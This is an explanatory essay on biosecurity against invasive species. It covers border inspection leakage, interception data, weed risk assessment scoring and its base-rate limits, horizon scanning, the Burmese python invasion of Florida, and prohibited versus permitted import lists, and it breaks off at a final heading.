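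New Zealand measures how much gets through by re-checking people and parcels that have already passed its border controls. In the year to June 2025, officers searched 13,316 air passengers on their way out of four airports and found that 1.06% had not complied with the rules, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *The Border Space* (2025). For high-risk goods, such as those that can carry foot-and-mouth disease or fruit flies, the rate was 0.29%. A similar survey of 4,037 parcels found ten with prohibited goods, or 0.25%. (The ministry reports 99.82% compliance, slightly better than this count implies, perhaps because it weights different types of mail.) The latest survey of cruise passengers and crew, covering the 2025–26 season, found three undeclared items (two jars of honey and a salmon bagel) among 3,593 people.

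Even when leakage is as low as 1%, more passengers can get through with goods that break the rules than officers catch. The Ministry for Primary Industries counted 2.05 million air arrivals between December 2025 and February 2026, and officers seized undeclared goods from about 3,400 of them. If the previous year's leakage rate still applied, roughly 21,700 others got through with goods that broke the rules, so officers caught only about one in seven passengers who failed to declare something. A further 15,600 people gave up goods that they had declared.

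Australia also re-checks samples of cleared passengers and mail, but the press mostly reports seizure totals. Schmidt reports in *More than 359,000 passengers intercepted by biosecurity personnel in 2025* that Australian officers intercepted 359,000 travellers at airports that year. That total doesn't show how many travellers got through.

### Infested plants that passed inspection

Live plants are one of the riskiest cargoes. Researchers estimated that about 69% of 82 damaging forest insects and diseases in the United States arrived through the plant trade. They also compared routine and more thorough inspections of 24 commonly imported plant genera in fiscal 2009. Officers doing routine inspections found reportable pests in 810 of 24,781 shipments, or 3.3%. When the same inspectors examined 996 randomly chosen shipments more thoroughly, they found pests in 118, or nearly 12%. If the thorough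 checks found every infested shipment, routine inspection missed about 72% of them.

With only 996 shipments in the random sample, the true share missed could plausibly be anywhere from two-thirds to three-quarters. The random checks also covered only seven of the country's 17 plant inspection stations, so some of the gap could reflect where the more infested plants arrived. But the thorough checks must have missed some pests too, so the true share missed was probably higher than estimated. The workload helps explain the result. In fiscal 2010, about 65 staff handled an average of 43 million plants each, or about six per second over a 2,000-hour working year.

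In October 2013, APHIS introduced hypergeometric sampling at plant inspection stations in New Jersey, Puerto Rico, Hawaii and Texas, according to the trade magazine Produce Grower. APHIS says on its website that it now also uses a shipment's origin, plant type and inspection history to decide how much of it to examine. Repeating the 2009 comparison would show how much these changes have helped.

### What interception records can show

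*Worldwide border interceptions provide a window into human-mediated global insect movement* (Turner, Brockerhoff and colleagues, 2021) combined 1.9 million records of insects that border inspectors intercepted in nine regions between 1995 and 2019. Inspectors had identified fewer than half of the insects to species, and these belonged to 8,716 species. The number of species was still rising steeply as records accumulated, and Turner and colleagues concluded that inspectors had found only a small fraction of the species being transported.

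Work and colleagues estimated that fraction for some American cargo. They used data from the random monitoring programme, in which officers had examined about 29,000 shipments between 1997 and 2001, and estimated the number of unseen species from the number of rare ones. If officers find many species only once and few twice, they have probably missed many others. The method, called Chao 2, adds *Q*₁²/(2*Q*₂) to the number of species found, where *Q*₁ is the number found in exactly one inspection and *Q*₂ the number found in exactly two. If officers found 40 species, 20 of them once and five twice, the estimated total would be 40 + 400/10, or 80.

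In unrefrigerated sea cargo, officers found 46 of an estimated 163 species (237 at the upper end), or 19–28% of the species arriving. In cargo from Mexico, they found roughly 30–50%. For refrigerated sea cargo, Work and colleagues could not calculate a share because the estimated total kept rising with every additional inspection. Officers there found a new species about every 54 containers. These are percentages of species, not of individual insects, so a programme can catch the most common species repeatedly and still miss most of the species on a route. Work and colleagues also estimated that 42 insect species had established through these routes in four years. That figure is much less certain, because it assumes that 2% of arriving species become established and because most of the 42 come from the refrigerated cargo estimate, which had not levelled off.

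Interceptions might still be useful as an early warning if the species that officers find most often are the ones that later appear in the wild. *Entry of exotic insects into Australia* (Caley, Ingram and De Barro, 2015) tested this for beetles, true bugs, moths and flies by comparing border records from 1986–2005 with discoveries of newly arrived species inside the country. Most of the species that had arrived successfully did not appear in the border records. Caley and colleagues suggest that these insects may have come by routes that nobody inspects, been overlooked by inspectors, or gone unidentified or unrecorded by officials.

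Among the species that officers intercepted, those found more often were more likely to have invaded, as expected if propagule pressure matters. But interceptions are an imperfect measure of arrivals, since officers destroy what they find. A pest that they catch reliably could be intercepted often and never invade, which would weaken the correlation even if inspection were working well.

Most routine records also omit inspections that found nothing, and officers choose what to inspect based on current concerns. McCullough, Work and colleagues (2006) studied 17 years of American records in *Interceptions of nonindigenous plant pests at US ports of entry* and concluded that this non-random sampling limited the use of the data for prediction.

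The records are more useful as evidence that a route exists. *Airline Baggage as a Pathway for Alien Insect Species* (Liebhold, Work and colleagues, 2006) showed that, contrary to an earlier report, Mediterranean fruit flies had been arriving steadily in luggage at Los Angeles, which could explain why the fly kept reappearing in California after eradication campaigns. Turner and colleagues found that species intercepted often in one region tended to be intercepted often in others, especially among true bugs and thrips, so a country can use pooled records to identify likely arrivals before its own officers have seen them.

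### Dividing effort between likely targets and random checks

Officers catch far more infested consignments if they concentrate on high-risk trades. Suppose a port receives 100,000 consignments a year, of which 10,000 come from risky trades with an infestation rate of 10%, while the other 90,000 have a rate of 0.5%. Officers can inspect 5,000 and find every pest in those they open. They would find about 73 infested consignments if they chose at random, and about 500 if they inspected only the risky trades.

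Suppose the infestation rate in the other trades then rises to 5%, perhaps because a new supplier enters the market. Those trades now bring in 4,500 infested consignments, more than four times as many as the risky trades. Officers who inspect only the risky trades still find 500 a year and have no reason to suspect a change. Their records also reinforce the old priorities, because every find comes from the risky trades.

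If the officers had kept 500 of their 5,000 inspections for random checks, they would have found about 457 infested consignments in a normal year instead of 500, but they would have noticed the rise. About 450 of the random checks would have fallen on the supposedly safe trades, where finds would have risen from about two a year to more than 20. With random checks, importers also can't be sure of avoiding inspection by using a category that officers consider safe, as the senders of the mislabelled mangoes may have hoped to do.

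New Zealand's exit survey shows how random checks can test whether it is safe to inspect some passengers less. Officers let passengers they judge to be low-risk use an express lane with fewer checks. The survey found that 98.98% of these passengers complied, about the same rate as for passengers overall.

Random checks are easy to cut when officers are busy, because they find little. In 2018 the United States suspended random cargo monitoring at six crossings on the Mexican border, including Laredo and Otay Mesa, while it tested a system that concentrates inspections on riskier goods. The trial has finished, but APHIS reported that monitoring was still suspended in fiscal 2025, so the agency's national figure for trucks from Mexico comes from only three ports.

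### Does inspection work mainly by deterrence?

Work and colleagues reported that American inspectors examined no more than 2% of arriving cargo. Unless the inspectors were extremely good at choosing which cargo to examine, they could have stopped only a small part of the pests that arrived. Supporters of inspection therefore argue that its main benefit is indirect, because exporters clean and sort their goods for fear of losing a shipment.

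How much inspection changes exporters' behaviour depends on their costs. Suppose a shipment is worth $50,000, officers inspect one shipment in 20, and they detect an infestation 80% of the time. They then catch 4% of infested shipments. If they destroy those, the exporter loses an average of $2,000 per infested shipment. An exporter with one infested shipment in ten expects to lose $200 per shipment, and has a reason to spend up to that amount on each to prevent infestation. That might pay for washing crates or switching off the lights that attract moths to a packing shed at night, but not for an expensive treatment. Inspection is therefore more likely to change the behaviour of careless exporters than of those whose infestations are expensive to prevent. It has little influence on exporters who cannot detect the pest themselves, or who know that the importer will bear the loss.

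APHIS's *Risk-Based Sampling* describes a similar incentive for traders to keep goods clean. Goods in which officers find fewer pests qualify for fewer inspections and so move through ports faster. But the incentive is weak for any one exporter, because the reward depends on the record of the whole commodity, which competitors can spoil. New Zealand applies the idea to individual warehouses that hold uncleared cargo, halving the audit rate for those that comply and doubling it for those that don't. The share that complied rose from 79% to 92% in about two years. Part of that rise may reflect the extra help that officers gave to poor performers, and a warehouse's compliance doesn't guarantee that its cargo is clean.

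There is some evidence that searches deter passengers from hiding items. Moran and colleagues found that when officers searched more bags on a flight, passengers voluntarily declared more items and officers also found more undeclared ones. The two effects were about the same size. Seeing a search may well prompt people to declare items. However, the causation could also run the other way, because declaring a mango may lead officers to search the passenger's bag. The data come from ordinary operations, in which officers could choose to search more on flights that seemed worse.

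The fall in New Zealand's leakage is harder to interpret. According to KVH's *MPI reports passenger compliance up* (2021), published by the kiwifruit industry's biosecurity body, the share of air passengers who left the airport in compliance rose from 95.3% in 2012 to 98.7%, largely because of much stricter auditing. Leakage therefore fell by more than two-thirds. But leakage falls when passengers bring in less or when officers catch more, and only the first would be deterrence. American approach rates, which measure what people bring, show no sign of a decline. The rate for air passengers moved between 7% and 10% from fiscal 2022 to 2025 and was slightly higher at the end. This suggests that checks at their current level are not making passengers steadily more careful, though they may still deter some, since the rate might be higher without them.

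Deterrence also weakens if traders can choose where to be inspected. European countries check goods only where they first enter the continent, so lax checks at one port leave other countries exposed. Bacon, Bacher and Aebi (2012), in *Gaps in Border Controls Are Related to Quarantine Alien Insect Invasions*, found a link between shortfalls in checks and invasions by insects that European rules are meant to keep out.

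Inspection probably deters careless travellers and traders, but nobody has shown that deterrence is its main effect. A government could measure deterrence with a fairly simple experiment. It could randomly assign importers of the same product to frequent or infrequent inspection for a year or two, tell them which group they were in, and then thoroughly search an equal random sample from each group. If the frequently inspected importers brought in cleaner goods, the difference would be the deterrent effect. Comparing inspection rates under the current American system cannot measure this, since officers inspect some goods less often because they were already clean.

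## Can harmful species be identified before they arrive?

An inspector can find a beetle on an imported shrub but cannot tell by looking whether the shrub will become a weed, so governments have to judge that in advance, mostly by comparing the species with known invaders. This works fairly well for plants. In tests across several regions, assessors rejected about 90% of the known major invaders and accepted about 70% of the harmless species. But few imported plants become harmful, so most of those that assessors reject would probably have caused no trouble. Predictions are also much weaker for species that nobody has grown outside their native range. For species that nobody has asked to import, including stowaways, governments rely on panels of experts.

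### Forty-nine questions and a score

The best-known screening method is the Australian Weed Risk Assessment, which Paul Pheloung and colleagues described in 1999. Australia has used it on every proposed new plant since 1997. The Australian Department of Agriculture says it grew out of a 1996 review, which found that a list of prohibited plants was not keeping out enough new weeds.

The assessor answers up to 49 questions about a species' history of cultivation, the climates it grows in, its record as a weed elsewhere, its undesirable traits, its plant type, and how it reproduces, spreads and persists. Most answers add or subtract one point, and an unanswered question adds nothing. An aquatic plant gets five extra points, and a highly domesticated one loses three. A record as a weed elsewhere can add up to four points per question if the plant's home climate closely matches Australia's. The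 assessor must answer at least ten questions, spread across the main topics, to produce a score.

Assessors accept species that score 0 or less and reject those that score 7 or more. Species that score from 1 to 6 need further evaluation. The table shows the scores for an invented garden vine from a climate like southern Australia's. The assessor can answer only the questions listed.

| Question | Answer | Points |
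|---|---|---|
| Does it grow in regions with long dry periods? | Yes | +1 |
| Has it established outside its native range? | Yes | +2 |
| Is it a weed of natural areas elsewhere? | Yes | +4 |
| Does it climb over or smother other plants? | Yes | +1 |
| Do grazing animals avoid it? | No | −1 |
| Does it produce viable seed? | Yes | +1 |
| How soon does it reproduce? | After four years or more | −1 |
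| Do people spread it on purpose? | Yes | +1 |
| Does wind spread its seed? | No | −1 |
| Do birds spread its seed? | Yes | +1 |
| Do its seeds survive in soil for over a year? | Yes | +1 |
| Does it grow back after cutting or fire? | Yes | +1 |
| Total | Reject | 10 |

Six of the vine's ten points come from its record in other countries. If nobody had ever planted it abroad, the same plant would score 4 and go to further evaluation.

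Real scores vary widely. With a version adapted for Canada, assessors gave cabbage and onion −9 and bull thistle, a spiny pasture weed, 31.

### How often the scores are right

When Pheloung and colleagues tried the method on 370 species already in Australia, they rejected only 7% of the plants that were not weeds. Researchers have since repeated the test in temperate and tropical regions, on islands and continents. Gordon (2008), in *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*, reports that across these tests assessors correctly rejected an average of 90% of major invaders and accepted 70% of non-invaders. Many of the rest fell into the middle category. A short second set of questions for those plants cut the share still undecided from 27% to 10%.

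Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues (2008) ran one of the more successful tests, scoring 158 species from 52 plant families in *Predicting Invasive Plants in Florida Using the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*. They rejected 92% of the documented invaders, and they accepted 73% of the non-invaders and rejected 8%.

The results were worse in Canada, where a panel of botanists, farm specialists and conservationists had sorted 152 species into 50 major weeds, 50 minor weeds and 52 non-weeds. Assessors rejected every major weed and 86% of the minor ones, but also 44% of the non-weeds. Ten of the 23 wrongly rejected plants, including the snowdrop and a tropical mimosa, would probably not survive the winter across large areas of the country. They were rejected because the method adds up points, so a plant that can't survive the winter can still reach the limit by scoring for traits such as toxic leaves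 or plentiful seed. Multiplying the chance that a plant survives by the harm it would do, as analysts do for pathways, would avoid this.

The probability that a randomly chosen weed scores higher than a randomly chosen non-weed allows a comparison between regions that does not depend on the cutoff score assessors choose. It would be 0.5 if the scores were worthless. When minor weeds count as weeds, it was 0.95 in the Czech Republic, 0.87 in Canada, and 0.79 in both Spain and the rainforests of East Africa. The scores have therefore separated weeds from non-weeds better than chance everywhere researchers have tried them.

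Accuracy also depends on the type of plant. Smith (1999) re-examined the 370 Australian species in a thesis, *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment*, and found that assessors had rejected 95% of the weeds in the daisy family but accepted none of its non-weeds. They also accepted none of the harmless grasses. Among legumes, the scores identified fewer than half of the weeds and fewer than half of the non-weeds, and 85% of the species went to further evaluation. This is a problem because grasses and legumes are the plants farmers most want for pastures. The sample included few harmless daisies and grasses, so the zero acceptance rates are uncertain.

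### How the test plants were chosen

All these figures come from plants whose fate researchers already knew. This probably makes the method look better than it is, but it is hard to avoid because a new plant's outcome can take fifty years to become clear.

*Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways* (Lonsdale, 2010) lists ways such tests can go wrong. The experts who score a plant may also decide whether it counts as a weed, or may already know that it is one. Doctors guard against this by testing blind. The Canadian assessors couldn't do so because they were familiar with their country's weeds, though they did exclude information from Canada. Researchers may also drop species for which they can't find enough information, and those are the hardest to judge in practice.

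The tests often drew on how plants behaved after they had invaded, but an assessor looking at a new species can see only how it behaves at home. The plant may grow larger and set more seed once it has escaped its natural enemies. A plant that counts as harmless in a test may also become a weed later. The Canadian test reduced this problem by including only plants introduced at least 50 years earlier. *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system* points out that tests also differed in how much evidence assessors needed before they answered a question. Part of the variation between regions may therefore come from the assessors.

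Predictions of which plants will become invasive depend most heavily on how the plants have behaved elsewhere. Parker (2001), in *Prediction and prevention of plant invasions*, reviewed the search for traits that identify invaders and found few that predicted consistently. Weedy or invasive behaviour in other places was one of the most useful. *How robust is the Australian Weed Risk Assessment protocol?* (2012) tested this by scoring 115 pine species for New Zealand and for Great Britain. The scores separated the pines that had established from those that had not, but might not have done so without information on how each pine had behaved elsewhere. Even with that information, they did not predict how far an established pine would spread.

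This limits what screening can do about a species that is new to trade, because its record as a weed has to come from a country that let it in and was harmed by it. Screening is therefore good at stopping a known invader from reaching another country, but much less good at recognising a harmful plant the first time it is taken abroad.

### Why most rejected species would have been harmless

Smith's main objection concerns the base rate, the share of candidate species that would become harmful if imported, and it would hold even if every test were run perfectly. If the base rate is 2%, 20 of 1,000 candidate species are harmful. Assessors who reject 90% of the harmful species and 10% of the harmless ones would turn away 18 harmful species and 98 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 116 rejected species, about 16%, would have caused harm.

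Most of the rejected species are harmless because the assessors screened 49 times as many harmless species as harmful ones. In a similar case with 85% accuracy, Smith calculated that 17 of 164 rejected species would have been weeds. If assessors are equally accurate with weeds and non-weeds, most of the species they reject will be harmful only when their error rate is lower than the proportion of screened species that are harmful. With 2 harmful species in 100, they would have to be right more than 98% of the time.

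Throughout the table, assessors catch 90% of harmful species and wrongly reject 10% of harmless ones, and only the base rate changes.

| Base rate | Where the figure comes from | Harmful share of rejected species | Harmful share of accepted species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Smith's lower estimate for deliberate plant imports | 16% | 0.2% |
| 5.6% | Smith's upper estimate | 35% | 0.7% |
| 13% | Tropical pasture plants brought to northern Australia | 57% | 1.6% |
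| 77% | The 370 species in the original Australian test | 97% | 27% |

In the original test, more than three-quarters of the sample were weeds, so almost any plant the assessors rejected was bound to be a weed. A quarantine office receives a very different mixture of plants. The share of rejected species that are harmful also depends heavily on the error rates. If 2% of assessed species were harmful, 19% of those rejected would be harmful at the error rates measured in Florida, but only 4% at those measured in Canada.

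Nobody has a good estimate of the base rate, the share of deliberately imported plants that become weeds. Smith multiplied a 20% chance that an imported plant establishes, the top of the usual range, by estimates of between 10% and 28% for the share of established plants that become weeds. The result depends on how broadly one defines a weed and on who is importing. The base rate was higher for pasture plants, as expected, because importers choose species that grow fast, tolerate grazing and spread, which are also the qualities of a weed. Australia had no reliable record of how many plant species it had imported, and Smith recommended using import records to work out the figure.

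### When a wrong refusal is worth making

The objection shows that a rejected plant is probably harmless, but a government may still be right to refuse it, because a missed invader can cost far more than a refused import. Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune published the argument in 1999 as a question of decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and the example above can be extended in the same way.

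Let *B* be the average value of importing a harmless plant, *H* the average net cost of importing a harmful one, and *p* the chance that a given plant is harmful. Importing a plant is worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, that is, if *H* is less than (1 − *p*)/*p* times *B*. Among the rejected species, 98 are harmless for every 18 that are harmful, so importing them is worthwhile if *H* is less than about 5.4 times *B*. Among the accepted species, 882 are harmless for every 2 that are harmful, so the limit is 441 times *B*.

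A government should therefore follow the assessors' advice whenever the harm from a harmful plant is between about 5 and 441 times the benefit from a harmless one. Below that range, it would do better to admit every plant, and above it, even the plants that pass are too risky to admit. Because the range is so wide, a test can be worth following even if most of the plants it rejects are harmless.

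Evidence from pasture plants suggests that the real ratio is often well above 5, because so many harmless imports turn out to be useless. Smith cites Lonsdale's study of 463 grasses and legumes brought to northern Australia as pasture. Fewer than 1% became useful without also causing weed problems, 13% became weeds, and 96% were of no use. Regulators can also reverse a refusal if new evidence appears, but they usually cannot remove an established weed. The Australian Department of Agriculture cites an economic study that found the system produced net benefits within a decade.

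Wrongly refusing a plant matters more when the plant has a large expected value, as a new crop might. Hulme (2003), in *Biological invasions*, makes the general point that a screening method has to distinguish invaders from harmless species more accurately than usual where the losses from wrongly refusing species outweigh the risk of missing an invader. A few refusals may account for most of the cost to growers, which an average would hide. It would make sense to spend more on evaluating the few rejected plants that somebody can show to be valuable, and to accept some wrong refusals among the rest.

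Assessors can also make the method more or less cautious by moving the cut-off, as Gordon and colleagues point out. In Canada, the cut-off that best separated weeds from non-weeds was 10 or 14, depending on whether minor weeds counted, rather than the standard 7. Raising the cut-off would let in more harmless plants, but also more of the species that do significant damage. The right cut-off for each country depends on what it stands to lose.

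### Doubts about the scores themselves

Hulme (2012), in *Weed risk assessment*, questioned whether the scores measure risk at all. He compared statistical models, scoring systems and expert judgement, and found problems with all of them. Assessors rarely state how uncertain a prediction is, and their own priorities can bias their answers. A forecast made at one scale, such as a whole country, may fail at another. Researchers seldom check how well the methods work.

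Hulme's strongest point is that weed assessments are supposed to predict harm, which ecologists find hard to measure. Where they have no good measure, they often use how widely a species has spread instead. Slides published by EFSA, the European Union's food safety agency, draw on Hulme's paper to warn that spread and harm may not be related. A common roadside plant may do no harm, for example, while a scarce one can ruin a particular crop. A method based on how widely species have spread would therefore predict spread rather than harm, and the pine study suggests that the Australian scores do not predict spread very well either.

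The lack of stated uncertainty is easier to fix. *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness, with emphasis on weed risk assessment* (Lonsdale, Pheloung and Caley, 2007) converted each score into a probability that the plant would become a weed, with a range, after correcting for the excess of weeds in the original test. An importer would learn that a plant has, say, a 10% to 25% chance of becoming a weed, instead of only that it scored 8. Most countries using the method still report the score and the verdict, which is a pity because a probability shows how much the decision depends on the assumed base rate.

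Many of the questions may also be unnecessary. In Canada, the answers to 23 of the 49 had no significant association with whether a plant was a weed. Plants that herbicides control well were more likely to be weeds, the opposite of what the scoring assumes, probably because people mostly test herbicides on weeds. *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation* (Weber, Panetta and colleagues, 2009) examined real Australian assessments and also found that a shorter questionnaire could be enough. That would save time, since each Canadian assessment took about eight hours.

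A classification tree, a simple form of machine learning, can find the useful questions by working out which sequence of yes-or-no questions best separates weeds from non-weeds. Lonsdale reports that a tree built in 2006 needed far fewer questions than the Australian method, with little loss of accuracy. More elaborate models face the same shortage of information because they can learn only from recorded introductions, which leave out most of the failures. *TEASIng apart alien-species risk assessments* found that 78% of quantitative models covered a single component of risk, usually establishment. Governments made more use of scoring systems, which covered more components, including harm, but relied mainly on expert opinion.

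Officials rarely learn whether a rejection was right, because the rejected plant is kept out. They could learn from the plants they accept. If a government recorded every import and checked decades later which ones had escaped, it could see whether plants that scored 0 escaped more often than those that scored −8, and set its cut-off accordingly.

### Searching for species that nobody has proposed

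Screening begins when an importer asks to bring in a species. Most insects, marine animals and microbes arrive without such a request, so governments need another way to decide which of them to prepare for. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for species that are not yet in a country but could arrive, establish and do harm. Officials use the results to decide which species need response plans and which ones inspectors and volunteers should learn to recognise.

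In 2014 the ecologist Helen Roy and colleagues published a scan for species that might invade Great Britain. Separate groups of experts covered plants, land invertebrates, freshwater invertebrates, vertebrates and marine species. Each group listed candidates and scored them on how likely they were to arrive, how likely they were to establish and how much they would threaten native wildlife. The groups then met to merge their lists. Of the 591 species considered, they agreed that 93 posed at least a medium risk. They rated 30 of these high risk and unanimously put the quagga mussel, a close relative of the zebra mussel, at the top.

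The meeting was needed because scores from different groups are hard to compare. Suppose each group marks arrival, establishment and harm out of five and multiplies the marks. A crab with marks of 4, 4 and 4 gets 64, and a shrub with 5, 5 and 2 gets 50. But if the botanists would have given the crab only 3 for harm, its score falls to 48 and the order reverses. Experts can correct such differences by explaining their marks to one another. However, a confident speaker can sway the others, and the final ranking does not show how far the experts disagreed beforehand.

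In 2019 Roy and a larger international team published a similar exercise for the European Union, which looked ten years ahead and scored spread as a fourth item. They cut 329 candidate species to 66 and judged eight to be very high risk, 40 high and 18 medium. The eight included the northern snakehead, a predatory fish from Asia, and the golden mussel, which fouls pipes and hulls much as the zebra mussel does. The EU has since added both to its list of invasive species whose import and sale are banned.

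The British scan soon proved right about two species. Biologists found quagga mussels in a river west of London in the autumn of 2014, the same year that the list came out. The Asian hornet, a predator of honeybees, turned up in Gloucestershire in 2016, and inspectors destroyed the nest. Neither arrival was difficult to predict, because the mussel was already common in the Netherlands and the hornet had been spreading through France for about a decade. The two cases show that the experts were watching the right nearby countries, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can foresee an invader from further away. The forecast did not keep the mussel out, although the early warning about the hornet gave officials time to prepare.

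The list's misses are harder to judge than its hits, because many harmful species that have arrived since may still be unnoticed. Some gaps came from how the scans were set up, since neither had a group for fungi, bacteria or viruses, which include some of the worst invaders.

Even a group of fungus specialists might not have helped against ash dieback. Foresters in Poland noticed dying ash trees in the early 1990s, but scientists did not describe the fungus responsible until 2006. It comes from East Asia, where the local ash trees tolerate it, so it had attracted little attention there. Nobody could have put it on a list before it reached Europe, because it had no name and no record of causing harm. Only a pathway rule, such as a restriction on importing live ash plants from other continents, could have worked against it.

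## Should live imports be banned unless proven safe?

Governments regulate imports of live animals and plants with either a prohibited list or a permitted list. A prohibited list lets people import any species not listed as harmful. A permitted list lets them import only listed species and keeps out all others until someone has assessed them. The case for a permitted list is strongest for species that nobody yet trades, because governments often ban a pet or garden plant only after it has spread in the wild. The case is weaker for species that people already keep and breed, since closing the border doesn't affect those already in the country. Nobody has cleanly compared invasion rates under the two systems.

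### How a pet snake reached the Everglades

The Burmese python comes from Southeast Asia. It hatches at about half a metre long and can grow to five metres. Guzy, Falk and colleagues report in *Burmese pythons in Florida*, a 2023 review, that dealers imported about 127,000 into the United States between the late 1970s and 1994, and more than 160,000 from Vietnam alone between 1994 and 2011. They warn that trade records are unreliable. American breeders also produced the snakes, and in 1993 the United States exported 591 and imported 139.

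Some captive pythons escaped, and owners released others. In 1979 someone found a dead python on a road at the edge of Everglades National Park, and in 1995 observers recorded a hatchling and an adult inside the park. For years people assumed each sighting was a separate escaped pet. Researchers first reported a breeding population in 2000, by which time the snakes already occupied a large area.

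In 2011, John Willson and two other snake researchers concluded that Florida's pythons probably came from a few pets that somebody released at the park's southern end before 1985. A popular account instead blames Hurricane Andrew, which hit southern Florida in 1992 and could have freed large numbers of snakes from dealers' premises. The researchers modelled how fast a population would have to grow to match the number of pythons people were finding. A population that started after 1990 would have needed 100 to 1,000 founders or implausibly high survival among young snakes. The locations of the early finds, mostly in mangroves at the park's southern end, didn't fit the hurricane account either.

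Later genetic work fits this account but does not prove it. Pythons in Asia have nearly twice as many gene variants as those in Florida, which suggests that only a few snakes founded the Florida population. But a large group of closely related snakes from one dealer could have produced similarly low diversity. There may also have been a second release. Between 2012 and 2018, biologists in southwestern Florida found pythons with a maze-like skin pattern that breeders had introduced to the pet trade in 1989. Nobody has recorded the pattern in the southeast, where the invasion began.

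The right policy depends on how the snakes got into the wild. Stronger buildings for dealers would be the remedy if a storm freed them, but if a few owners released them, only limits on who could buy a python would have reduced the risk.

### What the snakes did, and what it costs to hunt them

Michael Dorcas and colleagues reported in 2012 that sightings of raccoons, opossums, rabbits, deer and other mammals on night drives and road surveys in the park had fallen by 85% to 100% since the python population grew. Virginia Tech's *A Serpentine Threat* (2012) called pythons the "likely cause", which was reasonably cautious because the study relied on the timing and location of the declines. An experiment published in 2015 gave stronger evidence. Researchers released marsh rabbits at sites with and without pythons, and within 11 months pythons had caused 77% of the rabbit deaths in the park and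 none at the comparison sites.

People rarely see the snakes, even at close range. In one trial, people searched a 31 by 25 metre outdoor enclosure holding ten radio-tagged wild pythons, and had less than a 1% chance of spotting any given snake. At 1% per search, a 95% chance of finding a particular python would take about 300 searches. Forty traps baited with live rats caught only three pythons in four months, and farm machinery that then broke up the ground in and around the site turned up eleven more. About 97% of the park's land is more than a kilometre from a road, so most hunters never reach it.

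Florida has paid hunters to remove pythons since 2017. From 2019 to 2021, one state programme spent about $298 per python and found roughly one for every 11 hours of searching. Contractors for that programme and the regional water agency have now removed more than 19,000, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida Python Challenge 2026 winner* (2026). The state budgeted $2 million for removal in 2025–26, and the governor said a new partnership with a private company had tripled the catch in three months (WUFT, 2025). The hunters also earned about 60% more per snake, so the larger catch may simply reflect more hunting.

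The annual public hunt contributes less. In July 2026, 907 people caught 280 pythons in ten days, according to Popular Science's *280 snakes killed at 2026 Florida Python Challenge* (2026). Most were hatchlings, and the winner caught 96 after finding a nest. WGCU's *Most constrictors caught during annual summer python challenge were hatchlings* (2026) says organisers hold the event mainly to raise awareness.

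Biologists can find breeding females by following males fitted with radio transmitters. One conservation group tracks 40 such males and removed 177 pythons in the 2025–26 breeding season, according to Action News Jax's *Conservancy group removes over 8,000 pounds of invasive pythons from Florida county* (2026). The females carried an average of 70 eggs, so four of them could have produced about as many snakes as the entire public hunt caught. But the method costs about $1,800 to $11,000 per snake, and the group works in 200 square miles, less than 2% of the area where people had recorded pythons by 2021.

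Nobody knows whether these efforts have reduced the python population. Popular Science repeats an estimate of 100,000 to 300,000 snakes, but Guzy and colleagues say no reliable figure exists. They also warn that removing some snakes may leave more prey for the rest, which could help them survive and breed.

Florida and the federal government restricted Burmese pythons long after the snakes had spread. Florida began requiring licences to keep them in 2008, and in 2021 it limited possession to research, public exhibition and control work. In 2006 the regional water agency asked the federal government to ban imports, but commercial imports did not stop until March 2012, more than a decade after scientists had documented a breeding population.

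### Prohibited lists in the United States and Europe

The federal ban used the injurious wildlife list, which dates from the Lacey Act of 1900. The Fish and Wildlife Service can add mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians, molluscs and crustaceans that threaten people, farming or wildlife. Importing a listed animal then requires a permit, which the service grants only for purposes such as research and zoo display. Importers can bring in an unlisted animal without anyone assessing whether it might invade, although health and conservation rules may still apply.

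Adding a species usually requires a risk analysis, a published proposal, a period for public comment and a final rule. In 2007 the ecologists Fowler, Lodge and Hsia reviewed the list's history and found that listing a species took about four years on average. Many of the animals were already in the country when officials listed them. The python ban came nearly six years after the petition for it.

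The service can act faster. In January 2016 it banned imports of 201 salamander species to keep out a skin fungus that was killing salamanders in Europe, and took public comments afterwards. The listing came before the threat arrived, but it depended on scientists in Europe already having identified the fungus.

In 2017, a federal appeals court narrowed the list's reach after reptile keepers sued over the ban on shipping listed snakes between states. The court held that the statute covers shipments between the mainland and places such as Hawaii or Puerto Rico, but not shipments from one mainland state to another. Shipping an animal into a state that bans it is still a federal offence, so the legality of shipments between mainland states now depends largely on state law.

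The European Union's list is stricter once a species is on it. Since the first list in 2016, people may not import, sell, breed, transport, release or keep a listed species, although anyone who already had one as a pet may keep it until it dies if they prevent it from breeding or escaping. The list also covers plants. It began with 37 species and reached 114 in 2025, when an update added 26. The additions included Japanese knotweed, which gardeners brought to Europe in the nineteenth century.

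### Permitted lists in New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand's Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996 treats any species that was not in the country on 29 July 1998 as new. Anyone who wants to bring one in must apply to a government authority, which must refuse permission to release an organism that is likely to displace native species significantly or do serious damage to natural habitats. The importer therefore has to supply evidence about these risks before the species enters.

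Australia keeps a list of live specimens that people may import. Species in one part of the list, such as dogs and many aquarium fish, need no permit under the country's environmental law, though quarantine rules still apply. Species in the other part need a permit, often with conditions that restrict them to zoos or research. Anyone applying to add a species must provide a risk assessment, and the environment minister decides.

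| System | Unlisted species | Who has to act first |
|---|---|---|
| United States, injurious wildlife list | Open to import unless another law applies | Officials, to keep a species out |
| European Union list | Open to import unless another law applies | Officials, to keep a species out |
| New Zealand, 1996 act | Barred if new to the country | The importer, to bring a species in |
| Australia, live import list | Barred | The importer, to bring a species in |

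The difference is smaller in practice, because permitted lists usually start by accepting species already in the country. New Zealand's gardens held thousands of alien plants in 1998, and the act does not stop those from escaping decades later. If the United States had adopted a permitted list in 1990, it would probably have accepted the Burmese python too, because the animal was familiar and the trade in it was established. To keep the python out, the country would have had to act before the trade grew in the 1970s.

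Some governments reverse the default for particular groups, banning plants they suspect are risky before finishing a full analysis. Since 2011, American plant health officials have been able to bar a plant they suspect is a pest, or carries one, until they have analysed its risk. The European Union has done something similar since 2019 for about 35 groups of plants, mostly trees and shrubs that could bring in insects and diseases.

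### Who should have to prove what?

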